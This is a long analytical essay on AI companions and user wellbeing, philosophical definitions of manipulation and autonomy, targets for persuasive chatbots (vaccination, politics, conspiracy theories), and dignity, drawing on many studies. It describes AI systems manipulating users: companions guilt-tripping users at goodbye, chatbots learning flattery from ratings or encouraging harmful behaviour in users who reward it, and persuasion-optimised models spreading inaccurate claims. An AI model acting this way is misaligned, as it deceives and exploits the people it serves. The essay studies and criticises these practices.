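Many users believe their companions help them. Character.AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study described emotional support, better moods and less loneliness, though some also reported excessive use and withdrawal from other people. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 users for *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*. Some had practised difficult conversations with a companion before having them in real life. One Replika user on Reddit liked having the chatbot as a partner because they could say anything to it, which was a relief. These accounts are good evidence of how the conversations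 feel, but weaker evidence of long-term effects, because users can't know how they would have felt without the companion.

Yuan and colleagues also tried to estimate long-term effects from Reddit posts. They identified active Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika" and compared their language in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. The comparison groups were users of general chatbots such as ChatGPT, users of voice assistants, and people who never posted about AI assistants. They matched Replika users with people in these groups who had similar histories and checked whether the Replika users' language changed more than their matches' did.

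Yuan and colleagues found that Replika users wrote more about relationships and expressed more grief, which they count partly as a benefit because the users were putting their loss into words. But the users' language also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* says the analysis covered nearly 2,000 Replika users and calls it one of the first long-term causal studies of companions.

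It has an important weakness as a causal study, because interviewees often said they had turned to a companion during loneliness, bereavement or a breakup. If a user's partner dies in March and she joins a Replika forum in April, her posts will probably become sadder whether or not Replika has any effect. Matching her with someone whose earlier posts were similar doesn't solve this, because the death comes after most of those posts. People may also start using Replika well before they first post on the forum.

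### Is it attachment or addiction?

Researchers disagree about what to call a strong bond with a chatbot. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* treats some chatbot use as addiction and distinguishes escapist roleplay, "pseudosocial" companionship and endless pursuit of information. De Freitas describes such bonds as attachment.

The case for calling dependence on AI companions an addiction is incomplete. There is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, according to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review of how researchers define problematic AI use. Many studies adapt criteria from gaming or social media, such as preoccupation, needing increasing amounts of the activity, and distress without it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that questionnaires based on these criteria may confuse emotional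 dependence with practical dependence. A programmer who would struggle to finish a project without a chatbot might score highly without being emotionally attached to it. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of what happens when companions change or disappear, concludes that the evidence does not establish a clinical disorder.

Kirk and colleagues' results also only partly fit addiction. Their warmest chatbot produced less attachment than a moderately warm one, whereas a higher dose of an addictive drug typically increases dependence. They didn't find the damage to health that marks severe addiction. They suggest that displacement may be a better description, meaning that chatbot use takes time from sleep, exercise or friends. But their participants were ordinary adults who used a chatbot briefly, so the results don't rule out addiction in a small number of heavy users.

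Attachment is a weaker claim than addiction and probably a better fit, since people do seek comfort from companions and miss them. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) accepts that people and chatbots can influence each other and talk often about many things, as people in close relationships do. A bond can have these features without being as deep as a child's attachment to a parent, and a few points of extra sadness on a questionnaire don't show that kind of depth. The choice of word also affects what a company would need to change, since addiction suggests limiting use, while attachment suggests taking care over how a companion changes, says goodbye or shuts down.

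### Who took part in the randomised trials, and for how long

Warmth increased appeal and attachment without improving psychosocial health in randomised research, but this applies only to British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes each weekday over four weeks. Voice and topic made no significant difference for the 981 people who finished the randomised 28-day ChatGPT trial. The evidence for relief from loneliness is also randomised, and covers periods from a single conversation to a week. The links between heavy use and loneliness, between companionship and low wellbeing, and between Replika and distressed language don't come from randomised studies.

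These trials include few of the users who people worry about most. Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, so their results can't settle what happened to the teenagers in the lawsuits against Character.AI. Most of their participants also had no bond with a chatbot before being assigned one. A more informative trial would pay established companion users to cut down for several weeks, as Allcott and colleagues did with social media users. These users should see more of other people if companions displace friends, and become lonelier if companions mainly fill a gap.

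## When does influence by an AI system become manipulation?

A chatbot can change what people want without measurably harming them, as Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots did when they increased people's interest in AI companionship. Health scores alone can't show whether that change was acceptable. It also matters whether the new wish is the person's own, which is a question about autonomy, and whether the chatbot produced it by manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or subverts a person's judgement.

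### What makes a desire one's own

In 1971, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished people's desires for things from their desires about those desires. Someone may want to watch another video, for example, and also wish that it didn't tempt them. Frankfurt compared two drug addicts, one who hates his craving and one who is glad of it. Both take the drug, but only the unwilling addict acts on a desire he rejects. People who set time limits on their own social media use resemble the unwilling addict, at least while they are over the limit.

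In a related account, Gerald Dworkin describes autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's values. Someone who approves of all his habits but couldn't drop one if he stopped approving of it would lack part of this capacity.

Approval is a weaker test when a system can shape the approval too. In the earlier example of a novelist and a flattering chatbot, the novelist starts out wanting criticism and ends up wanting praise. By then the novelist may wholeheartedly approve of wanting praise, and Frankfurt's test would count the desire as the novelist's own.

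Historical accounts therefore focus on how the desire arose. Alfred Mele imagines a hard-working philosopher, Ann, and an easy-going colleague, Beth, to whom brainwashers secretly give Ann's values overnight. Beth now endorses her devotion to work as fully as Ann does, but she did not arrive at it through her own thinking, as Ann did. John Christman's test is whether the person would have resisted the process that produced the desire if she had been paying attention to it. This test separates the novelist from the piano pupil who came to enjoy practising. The pupil can watch the teacher's method at work without minding it, whereas the novelist would probably object on learning that the chatbot gave praise because praise had earned high ratings.

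The test is hard to apply because someone who looks back on the process may judge it by standards it gave her. Christman therefore adds the condition that nothing has distorted her reflection, but applying this condition requires a way to tell distortion from ordinary influence.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that an autonomous life requires the mental abilities to plan and choose, as well as two external conditions, an adequate range of options and independence from coercion and manipulation. He describes a man trapped in a pit with enough food, who can decide when to eat and whether to scratch his ear but has no choices that matter. A teenager whose whole class makes its plans in one app has a much milder version of this problem, even if none of the app's messages are manipulative.

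If autonomy requires freedom from manipulation, defining manipulation simply as whatever undermines autonomy would be circular, so manipulation needs its own definition.

### Four accounts of manipulation

**Hidden influence.** *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Researchers still use versions of this definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies an interface that exposes manipulative tactics to users, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user can't see.

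The best counterexample to the hidden-influence view is an open guilt trip. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. She sees what he is doing, feels guilty and cancels the trip. Defenders of the view reply that if she couldn't resist, he coerced her, and if she could, she made her own decision for bad reasons. This reply seems to stretch the word "coercion" and leave out what was wrong with the father's behaviour.

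Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on the victim's alertness. If a car buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to his pride, then by this definition the salesman hasn't manipulated him. As a guide to policy, the definition favours teaching users to spot tricks over stopping companies from using them.

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's mental states, such as beliefs, desires and emotions, fall short of the norms that apply to them. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), gives examples of these norms: a belief should be true, attention should go to what is relevant to the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy.

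Nagging is a problem for this account, because a parent who gives in to a teenager's demands for a new phone may have no false beliefs or inappropriate feelings. Noggle's 2025 revision adds that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a kind of mistake. But the parent might sensibly decide that buying the phone is worth it for a quiet evening. Sunstein (2025) points out in *Defining Manipulation* that manipulation can also prevent mistakes, as when someone manipulates a friend into not smoking.

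**Indifference to reasons.** Klenk himself sees manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator uses a method to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether it shows them any reasons they have for it, and would have used it even if it showed none. On this view, the father's guilt trip is manipulation, and so is the salesman's appeal to pride, whether or not it works.

This broad definition includes much ordinary selling and many dealings with small children. Klenk accepts this and treats "manipulation" as a neutral term, so we need a separate argument to show when it is wrong. The drawback is that calling a product manipulative is then no longer a criticism.

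**Failure to engage reflective choice.** *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Sunstein (2025) describes manipulation as influence that doesn't respect that capacity. Both definitions allow for degrees, so they suit products that mix information with pressure.

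The hard cases are choices that shouldn't involve much deliberation. Nobody needs to reason their way into love, but a seducer who knows how to trigger the right emotions is still a manipulator. The 2025 wording is also too broad, because talking down to someone fails to respect their capacity to choose but doesn't necessarily manipulate them. Sunstein concedes both points and doubts that any single definition covers all manipulation.

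### Four cases compared

Here are four products with enough detail to test the definitions:

- **An infinite feed** loads videos without end and chooses them by predicted watch time.
- **A companion** replies to a goodbye by saying it will be sad. The company kept this reply because it lengthened sessions.
- **A reminder** comes from a language-learning app. The user asked for a nightly prompt, and the app explained that it would mention her unbroken run of days because people hate to lose one.
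- **A flattering chatbot** calls a weak first chapter ready for publishers. It learned to do this from users' ratings, and nobody at the company wanted it to.

| | Hidden influence | Faulty mental states | Indifference to reasons | Reflective choice not engaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite feed | Doubtful, since users can see that it never ends | Yes, on the 2025 version, if they scroll on against their own judgement | Yes | Yes, to a degree |
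| Sad companion | Yes, unless the user realises why it says this | Yes, if it has no sadness to justify the guilt | Yes | Yes, if the sadness is feigned |
| Requested reminder | No | No | No, if it serves the reasons she gave | No |
| Learned flattery | No, because nobody intended it | Yes in its effect, but nobody attempted it | Yes, through the developer's choice of target | Yes, on the wordings that don't require intent |

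Most of these verdicts are inferences from the definitions. Sunstein does discuss a case close to the feed, in which a platform's default settings serve whatever keeps people online, including videos that many of them wouldn't choose on reflection. He thinks such defaults can be a kind of trickery.

The accounts lead to largely the same verdicts on the companion and the reminder, so a designer can remove the first and keep the second without deciding which account is right. But small changes to the cases would alter the verdicts. If the feed used private data to find when each person was least able to stop, the influence would be hidden as well as exploitative. If the language app rewrote its reminders to maximise the number of people who opened them, whatever their reasons for learning, the reminders would be manipulative on Klenk's account, even though the user had asked for them. Klenk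 applies the same test to a meditation app's notifications, asking whether the designers chose them to show people reasons to meditate or just to raise engagement.

The biggest disagreement is over learned flattery. It could have the same effect on the novelist as deliberate flattery, so the dispute is about how much intent matters.

### Can a system manipulate if nobody meant it to?

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four dimensions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An AI system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so raises its reward in training, as flattery did in the novelist example. But the system may never act on that incentive, perhaps because it had too little data to learn how.

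Carroll and colleagues use intent to distinguish systems that reliably act on such incentives from those that manipulate by accident, such as a system that tries replies at random during training and happens to send a manipulative one. They say a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective, without claiming that the system is conscious.

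Intent is difficult to measure. Under one definition, an AI system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it and benefited from it. Foresight is particularly hard to establish for a language model, since nobody can directly read what it predicts. Another approach is to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts in a way that preserves the influence. Williams and colleagues' chatbots showed something like this pattern, encouraging harmful behaviour only in the simulated users who would reward it. This is evidence of systematic influence, but not that the chatbots had a plan in any richer sense.

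The alternative is to look at the people who set the target. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that to manipulate someone, a person need only aim to get them to do something and be reckless about how. On this view, a company manipulates if it trains a chatbot to maximise approval and takes too little care over how the chatbot earns it. Klenk's account supports a similar conclusion, because a target made up only of ratings or minutes of use does not measure whether users have good reasons for what they do.

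The two approaches can disagree. A chatbot might pick up emotional blackmail from the novels in its training text, even though its developer never rewarded it for keeping people talking. Under Carroll and colleagues' test, there might be no incentive and no plan, but the developer could still have been careless if it released the chatbot without checking how it influenced people. Conversely, a system might carefully plan to change someone's mind using honest arguments that the person can see and assess. Carroll and colleagues would call that persuasion, because it isn't covert.

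The designer's carelessness is the more useful test for choosing an optimisation target. A company can apply it by checking its own records for what it rewarded, which versions it compared and why it kept the winner. If the target took no account of manipulation, nothing in the training steered the system away from it, and someone needs to check what the system learned. Such a target isn't enough to show wrongdoing, because a feed of recipes that people watch happily and don't regret could have the same one.

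A developer's responsibility also increases with what it knows, even if the chatbot stays the same. When a chatbot first flatters its users, the developer may only have been careless. If the developer then sees the flattery in its own tests and leaves the reward unchanged because the ratings are good, it has chosen to keep the flattery. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) proposes the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence but without human-like intentions or moral responsibility. Carroll and colleagues also insist that talk of a system's intent doesn't excuse its designers.

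Klenk suggested in 2021 that machines may be unable to avoid manipulation, because most of them couldn't grasp what a reason is. This claim is harder to defend now that language models can set out the considerations for and against a choice in detail. But a model that can give good reasons won't necessarily do so if its training rewards something else.

### Does all design manipulate?

Some designers reply that every product influences people. A feed has to put something first, and a companion has to say something when its user leaves. Noggle answers with the example of a crowded underground train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another. A passenger who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes could still have avoided that bump. Similarly, a company has to pick some order for its feed, but it is responsible for the rule it uses.

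Carroll and colleagues add that treating all intentional influence as manipulation would rule out useful systems. Software that chooses the order of mathematics exercises is supposed to change what pupils believe, and a person can reasonably ask a recommender to get them interested in mathematics. Under Sunstein's test, which is a workable middle position, default settings are generally not manipulative if nobody hides anything relevant and people can easily change them.

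### Emotion as a reason

Another objection is that these accounts make good judgement sound cold. People rightly consider how others will feel, and fear of a real danger helps them avoid it. Sunstein describes a girl who cries on hearing that her mother will miss the school play. If the tears are sincere, the mother learns something relevant to her decision. If the girl is faking, she is manipulating her mother, even though the tears look the same.

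An emotional appeal should be judged by whether the feeling it produces fits the facts. A chatbot that reminds someone that his brother has rung three times this week may make him feel guilty, and the guilt may be warranted. A companion chatbot that claims to be hurt when he logs off makes him feel guilty for no good reason, unless it can be hurt, which nobody has shown. An appeal can also fail this test when every statement in it is true. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep a friend off a flight by describing several recent plane crashes, which produces fear out of proportion to the risk.

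The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further and argues that manipulation is a common and often valuable part of human life, especially in courtship, and that it leaves people free to choose. She is right that the daughter who cancelled her trip made a choice. But people also want to achieve their own ends, and a false belief or misplaced guilt can prevent that without removing any options. Courtship also differs from using an AI companion because lovers can influence each other and learn each other's habits, while a user has no such influence over, or knowledge of, the company that compares versions of the companion's goodbye message.

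### Does a user who stays accept the tactic?

Carroll and colleagues hold that a person who knows about an influence has been persuaded, not manipulated, if they meaningfully agree to it, and coerced if they don't. The first claim is plausible, but the second seems wrong. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in online advertising who had no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, but starts to doubt her decision anyway. She never agreed to this influence, so by Carroll and colleagues' account she has been coerced, but "coercion" is the wrong word because nobody has taken away her options.

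Knowledge gives people some protection, as De Freitas found with companions' farewells. But a user may know that an app is trying to hold her attention and still not recognise the tactic in a particular message. Continuing to use the app is also poor evidence of agreement if she stays out of habit or because her friends use nothing else, a case where Raz's condition about options is relevant.

Consent is more convincing when someone gives it beforehand, to a particular tactic, and can easily withdraw it. Someone who opens a feed every day has agreed to much less than the language learner did. She knew beforehand that the reminder would play on her dislike of breaking a streak, she wanted that help, and she could easily turn it off.

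Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms ask people how much time they would like to spend on them next month, and later ask whether they approve of any change in themselves. The first question is close to Frankfurt's test, since it asks which desires people want to act on. The second is nearer to Christman's, but after months of praise the novelist might say the change was welcome. The platform should therefore also explain how the chatbot came to give so much praise, and then ask again.

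## What should an AI system built to persuade aim at?

A companion app that makes users feel guilty about leaving uses persuasion to keep them there. Other systems exist only to persuade. A health agency may want a chatbot that gets children vaccinated, and a political campaign may want one that wins votes. The obvious way to judge such a chatbot is to measure how much it changes people's opinions.

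### Early rules for persuasive technology

The Stanford researcher B. J. Fogg, who named the field in the 1990s, defined persuasive technology as interactive computing designed to change people's attitudes or behaviour. He did not count coercion or deception as persuasion. According to UX Magazine's *Towards an ethics of persuasion*, he advised anyone judging such a product to start by listing everyone with a stake in it.

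*Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander, 1999) proposed eight principles for designers. For example, designers should take responsibility for results they could reasonably predict, and never misinform people to persuade them. They should disclose their motives and methods, unless this would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal. The last principle, the "golden rule", is that designers should never try to persuade anyone of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves.

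If you would hate to be talked into gambling away your savings, the golden rule forbids you to build a machine that does this to other people. But the rule fails when the designer is sincerely wrong. Suppose a developer wrongly believes that the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer, makes girls infertile. He would be grateful to anyone who talked him out of vaccinating his daughter, so the rule lets him build a chatbot that talks other parents out of it. The ban on misinforming people won't stop him either, because he thinks he is telling the truth. The rule can also forbid too much. A developer who never wants to give up meat could not build an app for people who have asked for help giving it up.

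Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander accept that some people would consent to being persuaded of objectionable things, and rely on their other principles to catch these cases. They also suggest writing the rules as if you didn't know whether you would be the persuader or the person persuaded, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. That helps against selfish designers, but not against the mistaken developer, who would want parents to hear his warning whichever role he had. A better test would be to check the claims against evidence and ask the people being persuaded what they want.

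### What happens when belief change is the target

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion. About 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then used AI, validated against professional fact-checkers, to check 466,769 of the models' claims.

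Some of the models were optimised directly to change people's beliefs. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction, much as Chai's system did to keep conversations going. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of openly available models, and a small model using this method was at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence also added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. Personalising the arguments added only 0.4 points on average. Extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions raised it by up to 27%.

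Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also estimated what the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would do:

| | Average set-up | Most persuasive set-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
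| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation (the product of the two rows above) | 0.9 | 6.6 |

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, models persuade by making many claims, and become less accurate when they have to come up with more. A target of belief change alone rewards neither lying nor checking facts.

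The people being persuaded don't provide a reliable check on accuracy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that people's sense of having been lied to had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate. In the same experiments, AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of them world champions. The advantage disappeared when the AI had to write at human speed and length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Most of the shift in opinion faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

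An experiment on elections found a similar pattern. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The models changed preferences more than traditional video advertisements usually do. Scientific American reports that they persuaded less when they couldn't use evidence, and that models supporting right-leaning candidates made many more inaccurate claims. According to Nature Asia, this imbalance appeared even though the models were told to be truthful, so such an instruction doesn't guarantee equal accuracy on both sides. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which voters outside an experiment may not know.

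### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

The best-known case of apparently beneficial AI persuasion is a pair of experiments that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024. People described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and GPT-4 argued against the theory over three exchanges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the result as a 16.5-point fall in belief among 2,190 people, which was still present two months later.

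In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested why this works by changing one feature of the dialogue at a time. Belief averaged about 82 out of 100 at the start.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief |
| --- | --- |
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| People told beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
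| People told that this is a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more, so openness about the aim might still modestly reduce the chatbot's effect. But these results give little support for concealing the aim, which Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's disclosure principle sometimes allows. The second row matters more for the choice of target, because it shows that a chatbot that tried only to inform people changed their beliefs about as much as one that tried to persuade them. Most people still leaned towards their theory afterwards. Of those who began above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5% ended below it after the standard version.

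The same technique can also spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it.

| Model | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
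| Ordinary GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |

Without the instruction in the last row, the AI misled people about as well as it corrected them. People rated the misleading AI's arguments stronger, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. The instruction removed about two-thirds of the misleading effect and left the correcting effect roughly intact. A second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief to below its original level. Another model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

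The remaining 4.6 points are a problem. Under the instruction, fact-checking found that only 5.9% of the relevant claims supporting the theories were clearly false, although about nine in ten of the theories were false. A chatbot can evidently lead people towards a false conclusion with mostly true statements, by choosing which ones to mention.

### Four targets for a vaccination chatbot

Suppose a health service offers parents a chatbot about the HPV vaccine. A mother asks it whether the vaccine could make her 12-year-old daughter infertile. The service could judge the conversation in four ways:

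| Target | How to measure it | How a chatbot could game it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief shift | Ask how likely she is to vaccinate, before and after | Exaggerate the danger of cancer and hide side effects |
| Accuracy of her resulting beliefs | Test her on facts about benefits and risks | Drill the test questions and neglect everything else |
| Her later endorsement | Ask months later whether she is glad of the conversation | Flatter her, or leave her unaware that it misled her |
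| Quality of her reasoning | Ask for the best reasons on each side, and have her assess a new rumour | Supply polished reasons for her to repeat |

**Belief shift** as a target can penalise a good answer even when vaccination is the right choice for nearly everyone. If the daughter has a severe allergy to yeast, which is used to make the main HPV vaccine, a good answer should make her mother less willing to go ahead before speaking to a doctor.

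Stated willingness is also an unreliable guide to what parents do. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, randomly assigned 180 school classes in China, with 2,671 participating parents, to a chatbot or to the usual vaccine promotion. After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had booked or obtained the vaccine for their daughters, compared with 1.8% of the others. Yet the chatbot made no significant difference to how many parents said they were willing to vaccinate, or to their confidence in the vaccine. A team that measured only willingness would have missed the increase in uptake. The chatbot may have helped parents who were already willing to vaccinate follow through, since about 70% were willing at the start and many asked about cost, eligibility and booking.

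*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) found almost the reverse among 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Three minutes with a chatbot that encouraged vaccination raised parents' intention by 0.33 or 0.48 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot's style. Official leaflets raised it by 0.53. By 45 days the chatbots' effect had gone, and neither the chatbots nor the leaflets had increased reported vaccination. The trials differed in country, length and comparison group, so they can't show which chatbot was better. But they show that intention and behaviour can each change without the other.

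Optimising for **accuracy** means rewarding a conversation for bringing beliefs closer to the facts, in whichever direction. Suppose 80% of children get a sore arm after the injection and a mother thinks the figure is 95%. A chatbot that talks her down to 20% has moved her 75 points in favour of the vaccine but increased her error from 15 points to 60. Hou and colleagues measured something close to accuracy with ten statements about HPV, and the chatbot raised parents' scores by 0.7 points more than usual promotion did.

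Whoever writes the test decides which facts matter, so the test should include facts that count against the vaccine as well as for it. The service should change the questions often so that the chatbot can't just teach parents the answers. The test should also check what parents believe, not only what the chatbot said, because mostly true statements can still mislead. It can't mark every answer right or wrong, because evidence can settle whether the vaccine causes infertility, but not whether the state should make vaccination compulsory.

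**Later endorsement** gives the mother a say, which the golden rule does not. It works badly when the service asks too soon. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which people said, straight after the conversation, whether they would let AI challenge their beliefs again. The question is useful, but the people who preferred the misleading AI's arguments might well have said yes to it. The service could instead wait, show the mother what the chatbot left out, and then ask whether she is still glad she had the conversation. Some parents won't reply, and those who are unhappy may be the least likely to respond.

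**Reasoning** may improve without any change of opinion. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a political argument an AI assistant that suggested better ways to phrase messages. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither changed position on the policy, so measuring only belief change would miss these benefits.

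Training a system to change people's beliefs may also give it little reward for making them think. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages encouraging people to think an issue through were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

Reasoning is the hardest of the four to score. An AI judge might reward a long answer that gives reasons on both sides, even when the evidence strongly favours one. Testing the mother on new rumours is better, because she can't repeat what the chatbot told her. Whether she then consults a health professional is also informative, since a consultation lets someone else check what the chatbot said. In the Chinese trial, 49.1% of parents in the chatbot group consulted one about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the others. But rewarding consultations directly would soon lead the chatbot to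 send parents to the doctor whether or not they needed to go.

Accuracy is the best main target for this vaccination chatbot, because most of what parents ask has a factual answer. The service could test whether parents can apply what they learned to new rumours, and treat later regret as a warning. It should record vaccinations, since they are its purpose, but not reward the chatbot for each one. On political questions, where people disagree about values as well as facts, the quality of reasoning should count for more.

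### Does a good conclusion justify the method?

A public health official might object that this is too scrupulous. Sehgal and colleagues note that the vaccine prevents about 90% of cancers associated with HPV. An exaggeration that persuades one more parent may spare a child from cancer, and the child had no say in the decision.

The gain from exaggerating is probably smaller than this suggests. Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments did not significantly weaken its case against conspiracy theories, and the official leaflets did at least as well as the persuasive chatbots. When the evidence strongly supports a conclusion, an honest persuader has plenty of accurate arguments to use. Dishonest methods help most when the evidence is weak, which is also when the persuader is most likely to be wrong.

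A target also applies to every conversation. A doctor who lies to one frightened patient can consider that patient's circumstances, but a chatbot trained to maximise vaccinations will exaggerate even to the mother of the girl with the allergy. The sincere developer who fears infertility could also claim permission to deceive, since he too believes that he is protecting children. These arguments don't prove that lying is always wrong. Someone might rightly lie to stop a stranger from jumping off a bridge, but a rare emergency doesn't justify training a system to deceive whenever deception works.

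Deception can also damage trust. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander imagine bathroom scales that show a teenage girl a lower weight than her real one, to protect her from an eating disorder. If she finds out, she may stop believing other devices that are accurate.

Honest methods don't make every outcome acceptable, either. A chatbot could use only accurate statements to sell an expensive loan to someone who can't afford it. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's first principle rules this out, because the outcome would be wrong however the person came to agree to it.

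### Should a system persuade only when asked?

Companies would lose little influence under a rule against uninvited persuasion, judging by a field experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from no effect. A single open conversation on the subject moved them by 0.36.

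The main obstacle was a lack of opportunities to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, their average change was still only about 0.06 standard deviations. The result covers only one issue, which few people feel strongly about, and a tiny average effect could still matter if a company with hundreds of millions of users produced it during a close election. Users would also have good reason to object to a chatbot that secretly tried to change their minds, even if it failed.

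Still, "only when asked" is too strict if it means a chatbot must never challenge anyone who hasn't asked to be challenged. People with false beliefs rarely ask for correction. If a father wants help writing to his daughter's school that the HPV vaccine causes infertility, a chatbot that polishes the letter without comment has failed him. It should tell him openly that the claim is false, explain why, and leave the decision to him. This doesn't justify raising vaccination while he is planning a holiday, or returning to it after he has asked to drop the subject. The chatbot also has much less reason to volunteer an opinion on contested political questions, where it can't point to an established answer.

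Pushing people who haven't asked may also drive them away. In Sehgal and colleagues' trial, 72 parents in the two chatbot groups opened the survey containing the conversation but left before answering the main question, compared with 20 in the other two groups. Some may have left only because they found the chat tedious. In the Chinese trial, by contrast, parents chose what to ask, and the typical user asked 12 questions.

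Coaching is the clearest case of invited persuasion. Someone who asks an app to get her walking every evening has invited its reminders. But she hasn't agreed to everything that would get her out of the door, such as an invented health scare, or to the app sharing what it learns about her. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander distinguish devices that report people's behaviour back to them from devices that report it to someone else. If the app also sends a record of her missed walks to an insurer, it is working for a company she didn't ask to persuade her.

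## Does engagement-driven design violate human dignity?

A fitness app that gives an insurer a record of its user's missed walks may never harm her. Many people would still say the company had wronged her, because it used her for a purpose she hadn't accepted. Critics of feeds and AI companions often call this kind of wrong a violation of dignity. The word has several meanings, and whether engagement-driven design violates dignity depends on which one is used.

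### Four meanings of dignity

In 1785 Immanuel Kant contrasted dignity with price. If something has a price, something else of equal value can replace it. In a company's accounts, a new subscriber makes up for one who cancels. Kant held that people can't replace one another in this way, because each has a worth that nothing can equal. He based this worth on the capacity to reason and to give oneself moral rules.

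The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron treats dignity as a rank. Aristocratic societies reserved respectful treatment for people of high birth, and modern ones have, at least officially, promoted everyone to that rank. On this view, offending someone's dignity means treating them as a lower kind of person.

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall understands dignity as the standing to make claims on other people. If a man is standing on your foot, you can tell him to move, and he owes you that and probably an apology. You don't have to appeal to his kindness or argue that the world would contain less pain if he moved.

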